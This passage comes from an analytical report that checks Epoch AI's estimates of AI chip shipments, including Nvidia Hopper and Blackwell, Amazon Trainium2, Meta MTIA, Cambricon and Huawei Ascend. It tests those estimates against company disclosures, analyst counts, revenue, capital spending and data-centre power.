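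| Meta | 224,000 | 11% | 297,000 |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 8% | 216,000 |
| Google | 169,000 | 8% | 216,000 |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 5% | 135,000 |
| Total | 1,199,000 | 53% | 1,431,000 |

Most of these shares are averages of Omdia's figures and estimates by Bloomberg's analysts. The two sources appear to agree well on how purchases were divided among the companies. Bloomberg attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, for example, and Epoch AI gets 18% from Omdia. This agreement is not evidence about the companies' combined purchases, because Epoch AI scaled Omdia's five counts to add up to 45% of Nvidia's revenue before comparing them with Bloomberg's estimates. The scaling removed whatever Omdia's counts implied about the total.

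Omdia may have counted only part of the year. Confino (2024), in *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips*, reported the figures on 19 December, so Omdia must have finished its research before then. If the companies bought at a steady rate, six to ten weeks of missed purchases would explain the whole gap. That is possible, but the press presented the counts as purchases for 2024, so Omdia may have included a forecast for the last weeks.

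Omdia's spending figures also look slightly low. Omdia estimated that companies spent $229 billion on servers in 2024 and that 43% of this went to Nvidia, according to Xataka On's *This Is How Many Chips Microsoft, Meta, and Tesla Purchased From Nvidia* (2024). That comes to $98 billion, 4% less than the $102.2 billion of compute revenue Nvidia reported for almost the same period. If the $98 billion includes server makers' own parts and profits, the shortfall is bigger.

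A difference in scope is a less convincing explanation. Omdia's counts for the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent, about 230,000 each, include the H20, but American companies had no reason to buy that chip. Epoch AI's figure of 2.7 million seems to exclude the H20. Nvidia's hardware revenue for the year was about $99 billion. Subtracting $11 billion for Blackwell and $12 billion for the H20 leaves $76 billion, which is equivalent to 2.7 million H100s and H200s at $28,500 each, the middle of Epoch AI's price range.

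The hyperscalers' recalculated 46.7% share is based on revenue that includes the H20, but the count of 2.7 million chips excludes it. Multiplying the two gives 1.26 million chips, only 5% above Omdia's total. Excluding the $12 billion of H20 sales from total revenue raises the share to 52% and the count to 1.4 million. If Nvidia's Hyperscale group includes Chinese internet companies, which Nvidia's definition does not rule out, some of that $12 billion must also be subtracted from the group's revenue, and the count falls again.

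Price could explain the gap only if Epoch AI's Hopper price is too low. If the five companies' 1.2 million chips were half of the total, Nvidia sold 2.4 million at an average of about $32,000, the very top of Epoch AI's range for 2024. If their share was 55%, the average price would have to be $35,000, well above that range. The hyperscalers' discount slightly widens the gap, because it raises the number of chips they should have received.

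One buyer, Meta, said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, 116,000 more than Omdia counted. Meta never confirmed that it met this plan, but if it did, correcting Omdia's count for Meta alone would close between 40 and 80% of the gap.

### Nvidia's slide on the four largest clouds

In a March 2025 keynote slide, Nvidia (2025) put purchases by the "Top 4 US CSPs" (cloud service providers) at 1.3 million Hopper GPUs in 2024 and 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs in 2025 up to that point. Forrester's *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (2025) names the four as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Omdia's counts for those companies add up to 975,000, so Nvidia's Hopper figure is a third higher.

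Adding Omdia's 224,000 for Meta to the 1.3 million gives 1.52 million Hoppers for the five hyperscalers, and adding Meta's planned 340,000 instead gives 1.64 million. If those purchases were 50 to 55% of Nvidia's sales, Nvidia sold 2.8 to 3.3 million Hoppers in total. If the 1.3 million alone made up 45 to 50% of sales, the share of revenue Nvidia previously attributed to large cloud companies, the total was 2.6 to 2.9 million. Epoch AI's 2.7 million is at the low end of these results, while Omdia's counts imply only 2.2 to 2.4 million. The slide is good evidence that Omdia's counts are too low, and weaker evidence that Epoch AI's total is also a little low.

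The period covered by the 1.3 million figure is slightly uncertain. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA GTC 2025 Keynote Live Coverage* (2025) describes the comparison as Hopper's peak year against Blackwell's first, and the peak year may not be a calendar year. The next day an analyst described the 1.3 million to Huang as shipments for calendar 2024, and Huang did not object, according to the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC Financial Analyst Q&A* (2025). Huang also said the slide was meant to calm fears that the cloud companies were cutting back, so Nvidia had a reason to choose a flattering comparison.

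Nvidia's revenue provides a further test of the chip counts. Hyperscale customers spent $53.8 billion in the year to January 2025. Subtracting 11% for networking leaves $47.8 billion. If they bought half of the first $11 billion of Blackwells, they spent $42.3 billion on Hoppers. That is $27,800 each for 1.52 million chips, which is a reasonable price, but $35,000 each for Omdia's 1.2 million, which is too high for the largest buyers. The test is weaker if they bought nearly all of the early Blackwells, because the two prices would then be $24,000 and $31,000.

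The Blackwell figure on the slide is much easier to misuse. Nvidia counted two GPUs per package, so 3.6 million GPUs are 1.8 million chips. The figure also counts orders, not deliveries, as Huang confirmed when the analyst asked. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO says orders for 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs exclude Meta* (2025) reports that it leaves out smaller clouds and startups as well as Meta. Comparing the 3.6 million with the 1.3 million Hoppers as chips sold would count each Blackwell twice and include many that Nvidia had not yet made.

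For AMD, Omdia's counts agree better with the revenue-based estimate. Its total for the MI300X in 2024 closely matches Epoch AI's. But Omdia named only four customers, with Meta taking about half the chips and Microsoft about 30%. If its total covers only those four and other companies also bought the chip, AMD sold more than Epoch AI estimates.

### Capital spending and reported orders

Companies disclose their capital spending every quarter but not how much of it goes to Nvidia. An analyst can estimate that amount from a customer's share of Nvidia's revenue, then check whether it is a plausible fraction of the customer's capital spending.

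Meta is a good case because it relies mainly on Nvidia's chips. Its 11% share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue would have been $12.7 billion in 2024. Meta expected capital spending of $38 to $40 billion that year, according to Confino, so about a third went to Nvidia. If the share was still 11% in 2025, Meta paid Nvidia about $21 billion out of a $72 billion budget, or 30%. It is hard to believe that this fraction fell while Meta was expanding its budget mainly to build AI data centres. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%, which brings the fraction to 35%.

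The adjustment is sensible but not well established. Epoch AI also tried to estimate the two companies' Nvidia purchases directly from their capital spending, and got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, compared with the 13% and 21% it uses. Buildings and power equipment could also have taken a larger share of Meta's budget in 2025, in which case Nvidia's share of that budget could have fallen even during a boom.

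Nvidia's revenue is already known, and this check cannot confirm it. The check helps estimate the total number of chips sold only if Meta's purchases are known separately. If Meta bought 400,000 chips in a year, an 11% share would imply total sales of 3.6 million chips, and a 13% share would imply 3.1 million.

Other companies' budgets are harder to use. Amazon spends part of its budget on warehouses, and Google spends a significant part on TPUs and the data centres that house them. Oracle leases its data centres, so the "vast majority" of its capital spending is on equipment. Its budget was about half of Meta's in 2025, but Epoch AI attributes 7 to 8% of Nvidia's revenue to Oracle, more than half of Meta's share.

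Reported orders need the same kind of check. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for a data centre in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI. That is $100,000 per chip, about twice the price of a GB200 with its share of the rack and networking. According to an earlier report, Google ordered the same number of GB200s for about $15 billion, or $37,500 each. The $40 billion also exceeds Oracle's total capital spending of about $35 billion over the four quarters to November 2025.

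Epoch AI suggests that the $40 billion might cover a later expansion or equipment other than computers. Alternatively, the order may have been for 400,000 modules, since Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for a module with one Grace processor and two Blackwell packages. The price would then be a normal $50,000 per package. But 800,000 packages would need about 1.7 gigawatts for computing equipment, and the site had 0.59 gigawatts in March 2026. Whatever the explanation, an analyst who divided $40 billion by $37,500 would credit Oracle with over a million GB200s.

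Anthropic's order for Google's TPUs raises a similar problem. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPU v7s from Broadcom, which has spoken of supplying one gigawatt of them in 2026. Epoch AI converts the gigawatt into roughly 600,000 TPUs, using about 1,700 watts per chip. But $21 billion would buy nearly 1.7 million TPUs at $12,500 each. The orders may extend beyond the first gigawatt or include complete racks, or Anthropic may pay far more per chip than Google does. Until that is clear, the estimate from power is safer for 2026 because it doesn't depend on the price or contents of the order.

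### CoreWeave's fleet

CoreWeave is useful because it has disclosed both the number of GPUs it runs and the electrical capacity of its data centres.

| End of year | GPUs | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW |
| 2025 | not disclosed | 850 MW |

During 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Nearly all the GPUs were H100s and H200s, which are rated at 700 watts each. The rest of the power goes to processors, networking and other equipment. Epoch AI separately estimated 1,454 watts per GPU from the specifications of an H100 server. The close match suggests that CoreWeave's megawatts cover only computing equipment, because including cooling should have made the power per GPU noticeably higher.

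For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed only its power capacity, which grew by 490 megawatts. That would supply 333,000 chips if they were all Hoppers, or 217,000 if they were all B300s, which Epoch AI assumes use 2,258 watts each. But the B300s would provide more computing power, equal to about 540,000 H100e. An analyst who knows the megawatts but not the mix of chips can therefore be further off in H100e than in chip count.

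Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold to all customers outside China, after a delay. It estimates that CoreWeave added about 247,000 GPUs in 2025, with a 90% interval from 237,000 to 258,000, and had 497,000 running at the end of the year. The interval is too narrow if CoreWeave's mix was unusual. Because the mix comes from Epoch AI's own model of Nvidia's sales, the 2025 count is not an independent check on that model. The 2024 count is a much better check because CoreWeave disclosed it.

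To check the result, Epoch AI estimated what the fleet should have earned in 2025. It assumed rents of $2 per hour for a Hopper and $3 for a Blackwell, with customers using 80% of the available hours. The estimate was $4.93 billion, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

This match gives limited support to the chip estimate, because only $1.4 billion of the predicted $4.93 billion depends on the chips being estimated. The roughly 249,000 GPUs from before 2025 account for the rest, about $3.5 billion. If CoreWeave had added 20% more of the newer chips, the predicted revenue would be $5.2 billion, which is just as close to the actual figure. Raising the assumed utilization from 80% to 90% would by itself add $600 million.

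CoreWeave also owned chips that it had not yet switched on. Epoch AI's written method adds 79,000 GPUs for these, which would bring the total to about 575,000, but Epoch AI's final estimate is 520,000. The 79,000 appears to be everything CoreWeave would install in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave had already bought 40% of that, or about 32,000 GPUs. Adding only those 32,000 gives a total much closer to 520,000.

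### Adding up the buyers

Several companies can truthfully claim the same chip. Oracle buys the chips at Abilene, OpenAI uses them, and the developer Crusoe co-owns the site. The site had about 100,000 Blackwells by September 2025, and crediting them to all three companies would give a total of 300,000. Microsoft similarly rents chips from smaller clouds and rents them out to its own customers. Epoch AI avoids most of this double counting by assigning each chip to the company that owns it and ignoring rentals, although companies sometimes share ownership with outside investors, as at xAI's Colossus 2 data centre.

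Sales through server makers create another overlap. The largest direct customers listed in Nvidia's annual accounts include companies that assemble servers for others, so adding Dell's purchases to Microsoft's would count some chips twice. Nvidia's statements about hyperscalers should include hardware that reached them through server makers, but the company has to estimate those indirect sales from orders and other records.

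Capital spending is a poor guide to the chips a company uses, because some of them may be leased. Meta rents computing power from Google and CoreWeave, so those chips appear in Google's and CoreWeave's budgets rather than Meta's. Leasing does not distort a count of total shipments, provided that the analyst counts every chip under its owner.

Buyers' counts also lag behind sales because chips take time to install. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 22% between the October 2025 and January 2026 quarters. If chips took one quarter to install, a count of newly installed chips in the later quarter would be about 18% below sales, even if both numbers were correct. Epoch AI mixes installed chips with sales, because it estimates xAI's chips mainly from working data centres and the hyperscalers' chips from Nvidia's revenue. It therefore counts chips that xAI has received but not switched on under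 "other" buyers.

Those other buyers are the main obstacle to checking Nvidia's total. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers own about 60% of Nvidia's computing power, and that roughly a quarter belongs to owners it cannot list individually. These include dozens of smaller clouds, ordinary businesses, research laboratories and projects backed by governments outside the US. Nvidia calls the government-backed projects "sovereign AI" and said they made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, but smaller clouds own many of them, so adding the two categories would count some chips twice.

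Epoch AI calculates the "other" category by subtracting the known owners' chips from its estimate of Nvidia's sales, so the categories add up to that estimate even if it is wrong. For 2024, suppose the hyperscalers bought 1.52 million of the 2.7 million Hoppers. Omdia estimates that xAI and Tesla bought another 200,000, and CoreWeave added 197,000. That leaves about 780,000 with no named buyer, some of which smugglers took to China. If Nvidia sold 10% fewer Hoppers than estimated, the remainder would be about 510,000. No public count of the smaller buyers is accurate enough to show which number is right.

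## What company disclosures showed about the estimates

Chip companies occasionally publish their own chip counts, which let analysts see how far off their estimates were. Nvidia published counts for its two main generations of chips in October 2025, and Amazon published one for Trainium2 in February 2026.

| Chips | Estimate | Company's count | Estimate compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, outside China, to October 2025 | 4.3 million (Epoch AI) | 4 million | 8% higher |
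| Blackwell, outside China, to October 2025 | 2.54 million (Epoch AI) | 3 million | 15% lower |
| Trainium2, to the end of 2025 | 2.5 million (Epoch AI, January 2026) | 1.4 million | 79% higher |
| Trainium2, to the end of 2025 | 1.9 million (Epoch AI's later data-centre model) | 1.4 million | 36% higher |
| Trainium2, to the end of 2025 | about 1.4 million (from Morgan Stanley's packaging forecast) | 1.4 million | about the same |

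Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* expresses the most confidence in its Nvidia estimates and the least in its Trainium estimates, and the errors were smallest for Nvidia and largest for Trainium. But only two of the five estimates, Epoch AI's from January and Morgan Stanley's, were made before the companies disclosed their figures. Epoch AI's Nvidia model uses revenue for the quarter that ended on 26 October 2025. Nvidia published that revenue in November, after it had announced its chip count, so the count was already public when Epoch AI finished the model.

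### Nvidia's six million Blackwells

Huang presented the figures in a keynote in Washington on 28 October 2025. His slide showed 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwells shipped, and a forecast of 20 million Blackwells and Rubins in total by the end of 2026, all outside China. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) reported the slide but printed the Hopper count as "four billion".

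The 6 million Blackwell GPUs on Nvidia's slide are dies, and each package contains two. Epoch AI points out that this was in the slide's small print: "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip". Nvidia had therefore shipped 3 million Blackwell packages, 25% fewer than its 4 million Hoppers, although the slide gave the impression that it had shipped 50% more.

Counting dies instead of packages also affects the implied prices. The slide put Hopper revenue at $100 billion and expected revenue from Blackwell and Rubin at $500 billion. Dividing each by its number of GPUs gives $25,000 in both cases, but the newer chips come to $50,000 per package. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) compared the 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs with the 4 million Hoppers without mentioning dies. The number of packages grows two and a half times, half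 the fivefold growth those figures suggest.

Reports also differ on the period. CRN reported that Nvidia had shipped the 6 million "so far this year", while TrendForce reported that it had shipped them over the past four quarters. A summary at the top of the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025) refers to the first five quarters of production. If the count left out the quarter to January 2025, when Nvidia sold $11 billion of Blackwells, Epoch AI's comparable figure would be about 2.2 million and its error would be 25%. If the count included a forecast for the quarter to January 2026, Epoch AI's comparable figure would be around 3.5 million, which would be too high. The four-quarter period is the most likely, because it covers nearly every Blackwell sold up to the date of the speech.

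If Nvidia rounded its figures to the nearest million, they are consistent with Epoch AI's Hopper estimate but not with its Blackwell estimate. Nvidia could have rounded 4.3 million Hoppers down to 4 million. But to report 6 million Blackwell dies, it must have shipped at least 5.5 million, or 2.75 million packages, which is still 8% more than Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI adds that the head of a listed company would more likely round a sales figure down than up.

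The two errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, which is 6.8 million in the model and 7 million on the slide. But the model's total computing power is 7% too low, at 10.7 million H100e compared with 11.6 million for the slide, counting each Blackwell as 2.53 H100e.

Epoch AI may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hoppers, but moving the revenue from 300,000 Hoppers to Blackwells would add only about 220,000 Blackwells, half of what is missing. Epoch AI also suggests that Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell versions than the model assumes, or that the model's Blackwell prices are too high.

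Price explains the difference better. Epoch AI's counts and prices imply that Nvidia had earned about $100 billion from Blackwells by October 2025, at an average of $39,000 each. If the same revenue came from three million chips, the average would be $33,000. At HSBC's rack prices, which are lower than SemiAnalysis's, $100 billion would buy between 2.6 and 3.2 million chips, depending on how much of a rack's price goes to networking. So Nvidia's count gives some reason to prefer HSBC's prices. Epoch AI decided not to resolve the difference and has reported no change to its Blackwell prices.

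### Hopper revenue and the code error

Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at $126 billion, 26% more than the $100 billion on Nvidia's slide. Epoch AI multiplied Nvidia's compute revenue in each quarter by the estimated Hopper share for that quarter, and excluded networking revenue.

The two revenue figures imply very different prices per chip. If Nvidia earned $126 billion from 4 million Hoppers, it received $31,500 for each. At the $25,000 implied by the slide, $126 billion would mean about 5 million Hoppers, a difference too large to attribute to rounding. Epoch AI lists several things that could have inflated its revenue figure, including server parts, software and the cheaper L40 card. The L40 cannot explain much of the gap, because that would have required L40 sales of close to $20 billion, several times the only forecast for 2023.

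Nvidia probably rounded down its revenue from H100s and H200s. Subtracting Blackwells and H20s leaves about $76 billion of H100 and H200 sales in 2024. If H100s brought in only half of the $38.9 billion of compute revenue the year before, and 15 to 20% of the $68 billion in the two quarters to July 2025, the total is $106 to $109 billion, excluding sales from late 2022 and the quarter to October 2025. The true average price was therefore probably above $25,000, though perhaps below Epoch AI's $29,000.

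The code error that Epoch AI corrected in January 2026 also affects the Hopper comparison. The correction lowered the model's chip prices to their intended values, which pushed its estimate above Nvidia's count. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions to compensate, so the total ended up close to its previous level.

The original agreement with Nvidia's count was partly an accident. The model had come close to 4 million because of a mistake, and the prices that Epoch AI had actually chosen from the evidence gave a count that was too high. Raising the prices was defensible, because reports of H100 prices are vague about whether they include server parts. Lowering the estimate of Hopper revenue would have fixed the count equally well, and the slide's $100 billion figure supported a lower estimate.

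Nvidia's count can no longer serve as an independent test of the Hopper estimate, because a model whose price has been adjusted to give roughly 4 million chips will do so whether or not its other inputs are right. For example, if Nvidia really sold 4 million Hoppers for $110 billion, or $27,500 each, a model with revenue of $126 billion and a price of $31,500 would also give 4 million, although both inputs would be about 15% too high. The model could also put the wrong number of chips in each year, since Nvidia disclosed only the total.

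Epoch AI still describes its Nvidia estimates as "corroborated by direct disclosures", which overstates the support for its Hopper estimate. The Blackwell comparison is more informative, even though the estimate matched the disclosure poorly, because Epoch AI does not report adjusting its Blackwell prices to match the disclosure. A new test of the Hopper estimate would need a number that Epoch AI has not used, such as Nvidia's worldwide Hopper sales in a single year.

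### Amazon's Trainium2

Epoch AI published its first estimate of Trainium2, 2.5 million chips, in early January 2026. A month later, Amazon (2026) announced that it had "landed" 1.4 million. On the earnings call, the company said "over 1.4 million", according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. The figure is therefore a minimum, but Amazon would presumably have given a higher one if the total had reached 1.5 million.

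Epoch AI had worked from data centres. Amazon was building two large sites for the AI company Anthropic as part of Project Rainier, one in New Carlisle, Indiana, and one in Madison, Mississippi. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips at those sites from satellite images and Amazon's statements, then scaled up to Amazon's whole fleet:

total Trainium2 = chips at the two sites ÷ (the sites' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2)

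In its current version, Epoch AI puts about 714,000 chips at New Carlisle and 320,000 at Madison, for a total of 1.03 million. It estimates that the two sites hold 70 to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s, and that Anthropic accounts for 60 to 90% of the whole fleet. The resulting estimate for the fleet is 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure falls just inside that interval, but this is a weak success because Epoch AI already knew the figure when it published the interval. An interval of Epoch AI's usual width around the January estimate, about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, would have run from 1.7 to 3.75 million and excluded Amazon's figure.

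The two sites held 41% of Amazon's Trainium2s if the total was 2.5 million, 54% if it was 1.9 million, and 74% if it was 1.4 million. If the site counts are right, Epoch AI's mistake was to assume that Amazon had many Trainium2s elsewhere. A share of 74% fits Epoch AI's ranges only if both of its percentages are near their upper limits.

But the site counts themselves look too high. Technology Magazine's *How is Andy Jassy Driving Amazon’s AI and Cloud Expansion?* reported that Project Rainier had nearly 500,000 chips when it launched in October 2025, and Amazon still described it as having "500,000+" the following February. Epoch AI notes that Amazon often uses the project's name for New Carlisle alone. With 500,000 chips at New Carlisle instead of 714,000, and the middle of Epoch AI's range for each share, the formula gives 1.41 million.

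Epoch AI's own timeline supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI now estimates that Amazon received about 300,000 Trainium2s in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025, or 750,000 in total. It also estimates that the two sites had 750,000 running by the middle of 2025. Both estimates can be right only if Amazon sent every Trainium2 it had to those sites and switched them on at once. That would contradict SemiAnalysis's report that Anthropic already had Trainium capacity before the sites opened, equal to about 15% of what it had at the end of the year.

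Technology Magazine also reported Amazon's statement that Anthropic would use one million Trainium2s by the end of 2025. If that was Anthropic's total, and Anthropic used three-quarters of the fleet, Amazon had about 1.3 million. Epoch AI read the one million as a plan for New Carlisle alone. Under its model, Anthropic had 1.33 million chips, a third more than Amazon had announced.

Morgan Stanley's forecast of 1.1 million Trainium2s for 2025 was much more accurate, although the bank made it in February of that year, based on Amazon's allocation of packaging capacity. Adding Epoch AI's 300,000 for 2024 would be partly circular, because Epoch AI calculated that number from Amazon's 1.4 million. A separate source, SemiAnalysis's production chart, shows about four times as many Trainium2s in 2025 as in 2024. Combined with Morgan Stanley's forecast, that ratio implies 275,000 for 2024 and 1.375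 million in total. One good forecast does not show that packaging is always the better guide, and the bank also expected 180,000 Trainium3s in 2025, though that chip became generally available only in December. Still, an analyst who had compared estimates from the two methods in January would have seen that they differed by more than a million chips.

The check against memory supply would not have caught the mistake. Each Trainium2 chip has 96 gigabytes of memory, so an extra 1.1 million chips would have needed about $1.6 billion of it. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 leaves $3.5 billion of memory without a known user, which is more than enough to cover those chips.

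In March 2026 Epoch AI dropped the data-centre estimate and adopted Amazon's number. The change removed about 720,000 H100e, which is 44% of its earlier Trainium2 estimate but less than 4% of its worldwide estimate.

### Older Amazon chips and Meta's MTIA

Amazon has not published a count of its earlier accelerators, Trainium1 and Inferentia, and estimates for 2024 differ by a factor of five. In SemiAnalysis's chart, production of these chips in 2024 is about 14% of all Trainium2 production in 2024 and 2025. With a Trainium2 total of 1.4 million, that is roughly 200,000 older chips. Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips of all kinds in 2024. Subtracting 300,000 Trainium2s leaves about a million older chips.

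Epoch AI points out that Omdia could have included more Trainium2s than that, but Amazon's disclosure limits how many. If Amazon deployed only 200,000 older chips, Omdia's total would require 1.1 million Trainium2s in 2024 and leave about 300,000 for all of 2025, which is very hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement that Trainium2 revenue grew by 150% in a single quarter of 2025. Either Amazon deployed about a million older chips, or Omdia's total is too high. Some of the gap could also come from chips that Amazon's suppliers made in 2023 and Amazon installed in 2024, since SemiAnalysis counted production and Omdia counted deployment.

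The large difference in the number of chips makes only a small difference in computing power, because each older chip has about 30% of a Trainium2's rated speed. That is equivalent to 0.2 H100e per older chip, so the two possible totals are 40,000 and 200,000 H100e.

Meta's disclosure is much vaguer. In March 2026 the company said it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, which could mean 200,000 or 900,000 but rules out any estimate above a million. Meta's spending provides a rough check on the lower numbers. In 2024 Meta paid $987 million to Broadcom, its partner on the chip. If all of that went to accelerators at $2,700 each, Epoch AI's median price for Google's small TPU v5e, it would have bought about 365,000 chips.

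Epoch AI leaves Meta's MTIA chips out of its database. It expects most of them to be the older MTIA 100 and 200, which each have a small fraction of an H100's speed. Meta gave a vague count of the chips but did not disclose the mix of models, which matters more than the count.

### Cambricon's units

Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, gives exact unit counts in its annual report, but they are hard to interpret. In 2025 it produced 127,673 units and sold 117,436. The report gives growth rates of 409.84% for production and 201.57% for sales, which imply that Cambricon produced about 25,000 units in 2024 and sold about 38,900. Either it sold stock from earlier years to cover the difference of about 13,900 units, or the two numbers cover different products.

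Epoch AI assumes that the 25,000 were all Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main accelerator, and that the other 13,900 were edge chips, which go into cameras and other small devices. Cambricon's edge revenue in 2024 was 6.54 million yuan, or about 470 yuan ($65) per chip, which is a believable price for an edge chip. Outside estimates also put shipments of the 590 at 25,000 to 26,000.

The weakness of this explanation is that Epoch AI itself describes both of Cambricon's totals as covering all its products. If so, the edge chips should appear in production as well as in sales, and they cannot account for the difference unless Cambricon made them before 2024. The simpler explanation is that Cambricon sold chips from stock, which could have been edge chips, older accelerators or 590s.

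Prices suggest that most of Cambricon's 38,900 units in 2024 were not 590s. If they all were, the average price was about 30,000 yuan. The same calculation for 2025 gives 55,000 yuan, an increase of over 80% for the same chip. Epoch AI's reading implies a more plausible rise of 26%, particularly as new export controls had removed Nvidia's H20 from the market.

The problem is minor in 2025, when subtracting an estimated 7,200 edge chips leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s, 6% below the total for all products. But the growth rate still depends on how many 590s Cambricon sold in 2024. Sales rose 4.4-fold if it sold 25,000 that year, and about threefold if it sold 38,900.

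### Counts from later in 2026

In April, Amazon (2026) also announced that it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous twelve months, and that more than half were Trainium. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, including its projection for early 2026, give about 1.3 million Trainium2s for that period. That is 61% of Amazon's total, which is consistent with "more than half", but a wide range of other estimates would be too.

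Most of the remaining 800,000 chips were presumably Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the four quarters to April 2026 was about $230 billion, and Epoch AI estimated Amazon's share at 8% in 2024. If that share still applied, Amazon paid Nvidia about $18 billion, of which perhaps $15 billion was for compute. At $40,000 per package, that would buy about 370,000 packages, less than half of the 800,000. The numbers fit much better if Amazon follows Nvidia and counts each Blackwell as two GPUs. This is only a suspicion, because Amazon's share of Nvidia's sales may also have grown, but it matters when adding the 2.1 million to a count of packages.

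In July, Amazon reported revenue for its chip business but no number of chips (Amazon, 2026). In October its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 2.25 million chips a year. According to the quotation in 鲍 (2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, Jassy was speaking of AI accelerators in general, so the figure is not a count of Trainium chips.

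The October rate is only 7% above the April total, although Amazon planned to raise its capital spending from $128 billion in 2025 to $220 billion in 2026. Newer chips are more powerful and cost more, so spending should grow faster than the number of chips. The comparison also mixes two stages, since the April total covers chips landed and the October rate covers chips installed. If deliveries have grown much faster than installation, the October rate understates what Amazon is buying.

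Nvidia's next major update contained no chip count. In March 2026 Huang raised the forecast for Blackwell and Rubin to at least $1 trillion of revenue through 2027, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The revenue forecasts also need careful reading, because the company has had to correct one. Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s CEO “Misspoke” About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin* reported that Huang had first presented the earlier $500 billion as sales over the next five quarters, and that Nvidia's finance team had to explain that the amount still to come was lower.

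The October 2025 count is quickly becoming less useful. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, more than it had reported for all its Hoppers. The forecast of 20 million dies, or 10 million packages, by the end of 2026 can still be checked roughly. Nvidia's data-centre revenue over the four quarters after the count was about $334 billion. If 80% of that came from compute, including $20 billion from Rubin, the remaining compute revenue would cover 5.7 million chips at the B300's price of $43,000. Adding the first 3 million Blackwells and a few hundred thousand Rubins gives about 9 million by October 2026, and two more months of sales would make it around 10 million.

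That result depends on the same Blackwell prices that looked too high a year earlier. If those prices are still 15% too high, Nvidia has already passed 10 million. Even a seller's own forecast is also weaker evidence than a count. Intel told investors to expect sales of 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 accelerators in 2025, then wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory midway through the year.

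## China: Huawei's output and smuggled Nvidia chips

Huawei does not disclose how many Ascend chips it sells, so estimates cannot be checked against a company count. Almost all the Ascend chips it produced in 2024 and 2025 were either the 910B, which has one die, or the 910C, which has two. By the speed ratings Epoch AI uses, a 910B equals about 0.34 H100e and a 910C about 0.78. Two analysts who agree on the number of chips can therefore differ by more than a factor of two on total computing power if they assume different mixes of the two models.

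### Estimates for 2025

The published figures for 2025 describe different things. According to TechPowerUp, the *Financial Times* reported early that year that Huawei planned to make about 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs. In June, Jeffrey Kessler said Huawei would be able to make at most 200,000 Ascends.

Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 910Cs for 2025 comes from Huawei's target for 2026. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that Huawei planned to make 600,000 in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level (*Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, reprinted in Gulf News, 2025). Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year* adds that Bloomberg projected up to one million dies for the whole Ascend line in 2025, a figure that reflected Huawei's inventory.

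Two financial firms gave higher totals. Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each model, and Mizuho estimated more than 700,000 chips. In September, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis projected shipments of 805,000 for the year, based on Huawei's supplies of dies and memory. After the year ended, the market-research firm IDC put Huawei's shipments at about 812,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

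| Estimator | Chips in 2025 | What the figure describes | Dies needed | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | up to 200,000 | Capacity | 200,000–400,000 | 70,000–160,000 |
| Financial Times, early 2025 | 400,000 | Production plan | 500,000 | 180,000 |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | about 300,000 910Cs | Production, inferred from a 2026 target | 600,000 of up to 1 million | 230,000, without 910Bs |
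| Bernstein | 700,000 | Production | 1.05 million | 390,000 |
| Mizuho | over 700,000 | Shipments | mix unknown | mix unknown |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 805,000 | Projected shipments | 1.46 million | 560,000 |
| IDC, after year-end | about 812,000 | Shipments | mix unknown | 280,000–640,000 |

Some of these estimates are closer than they look when counted in dies. Bloomberg's 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 of its maximum of one million dies. If the other 400,000 went into 910Bs, the total would be 700,000 chips, the same as Bernstein's figure. SemiAnalysis's 805,000 chips need 46% more dies than Bloomberg's maximum. The main disagreement is therefore between about 1 million and about 1.5 million dies, which is a proportionally smaller gap than between 300,000 and 805,000 chips.

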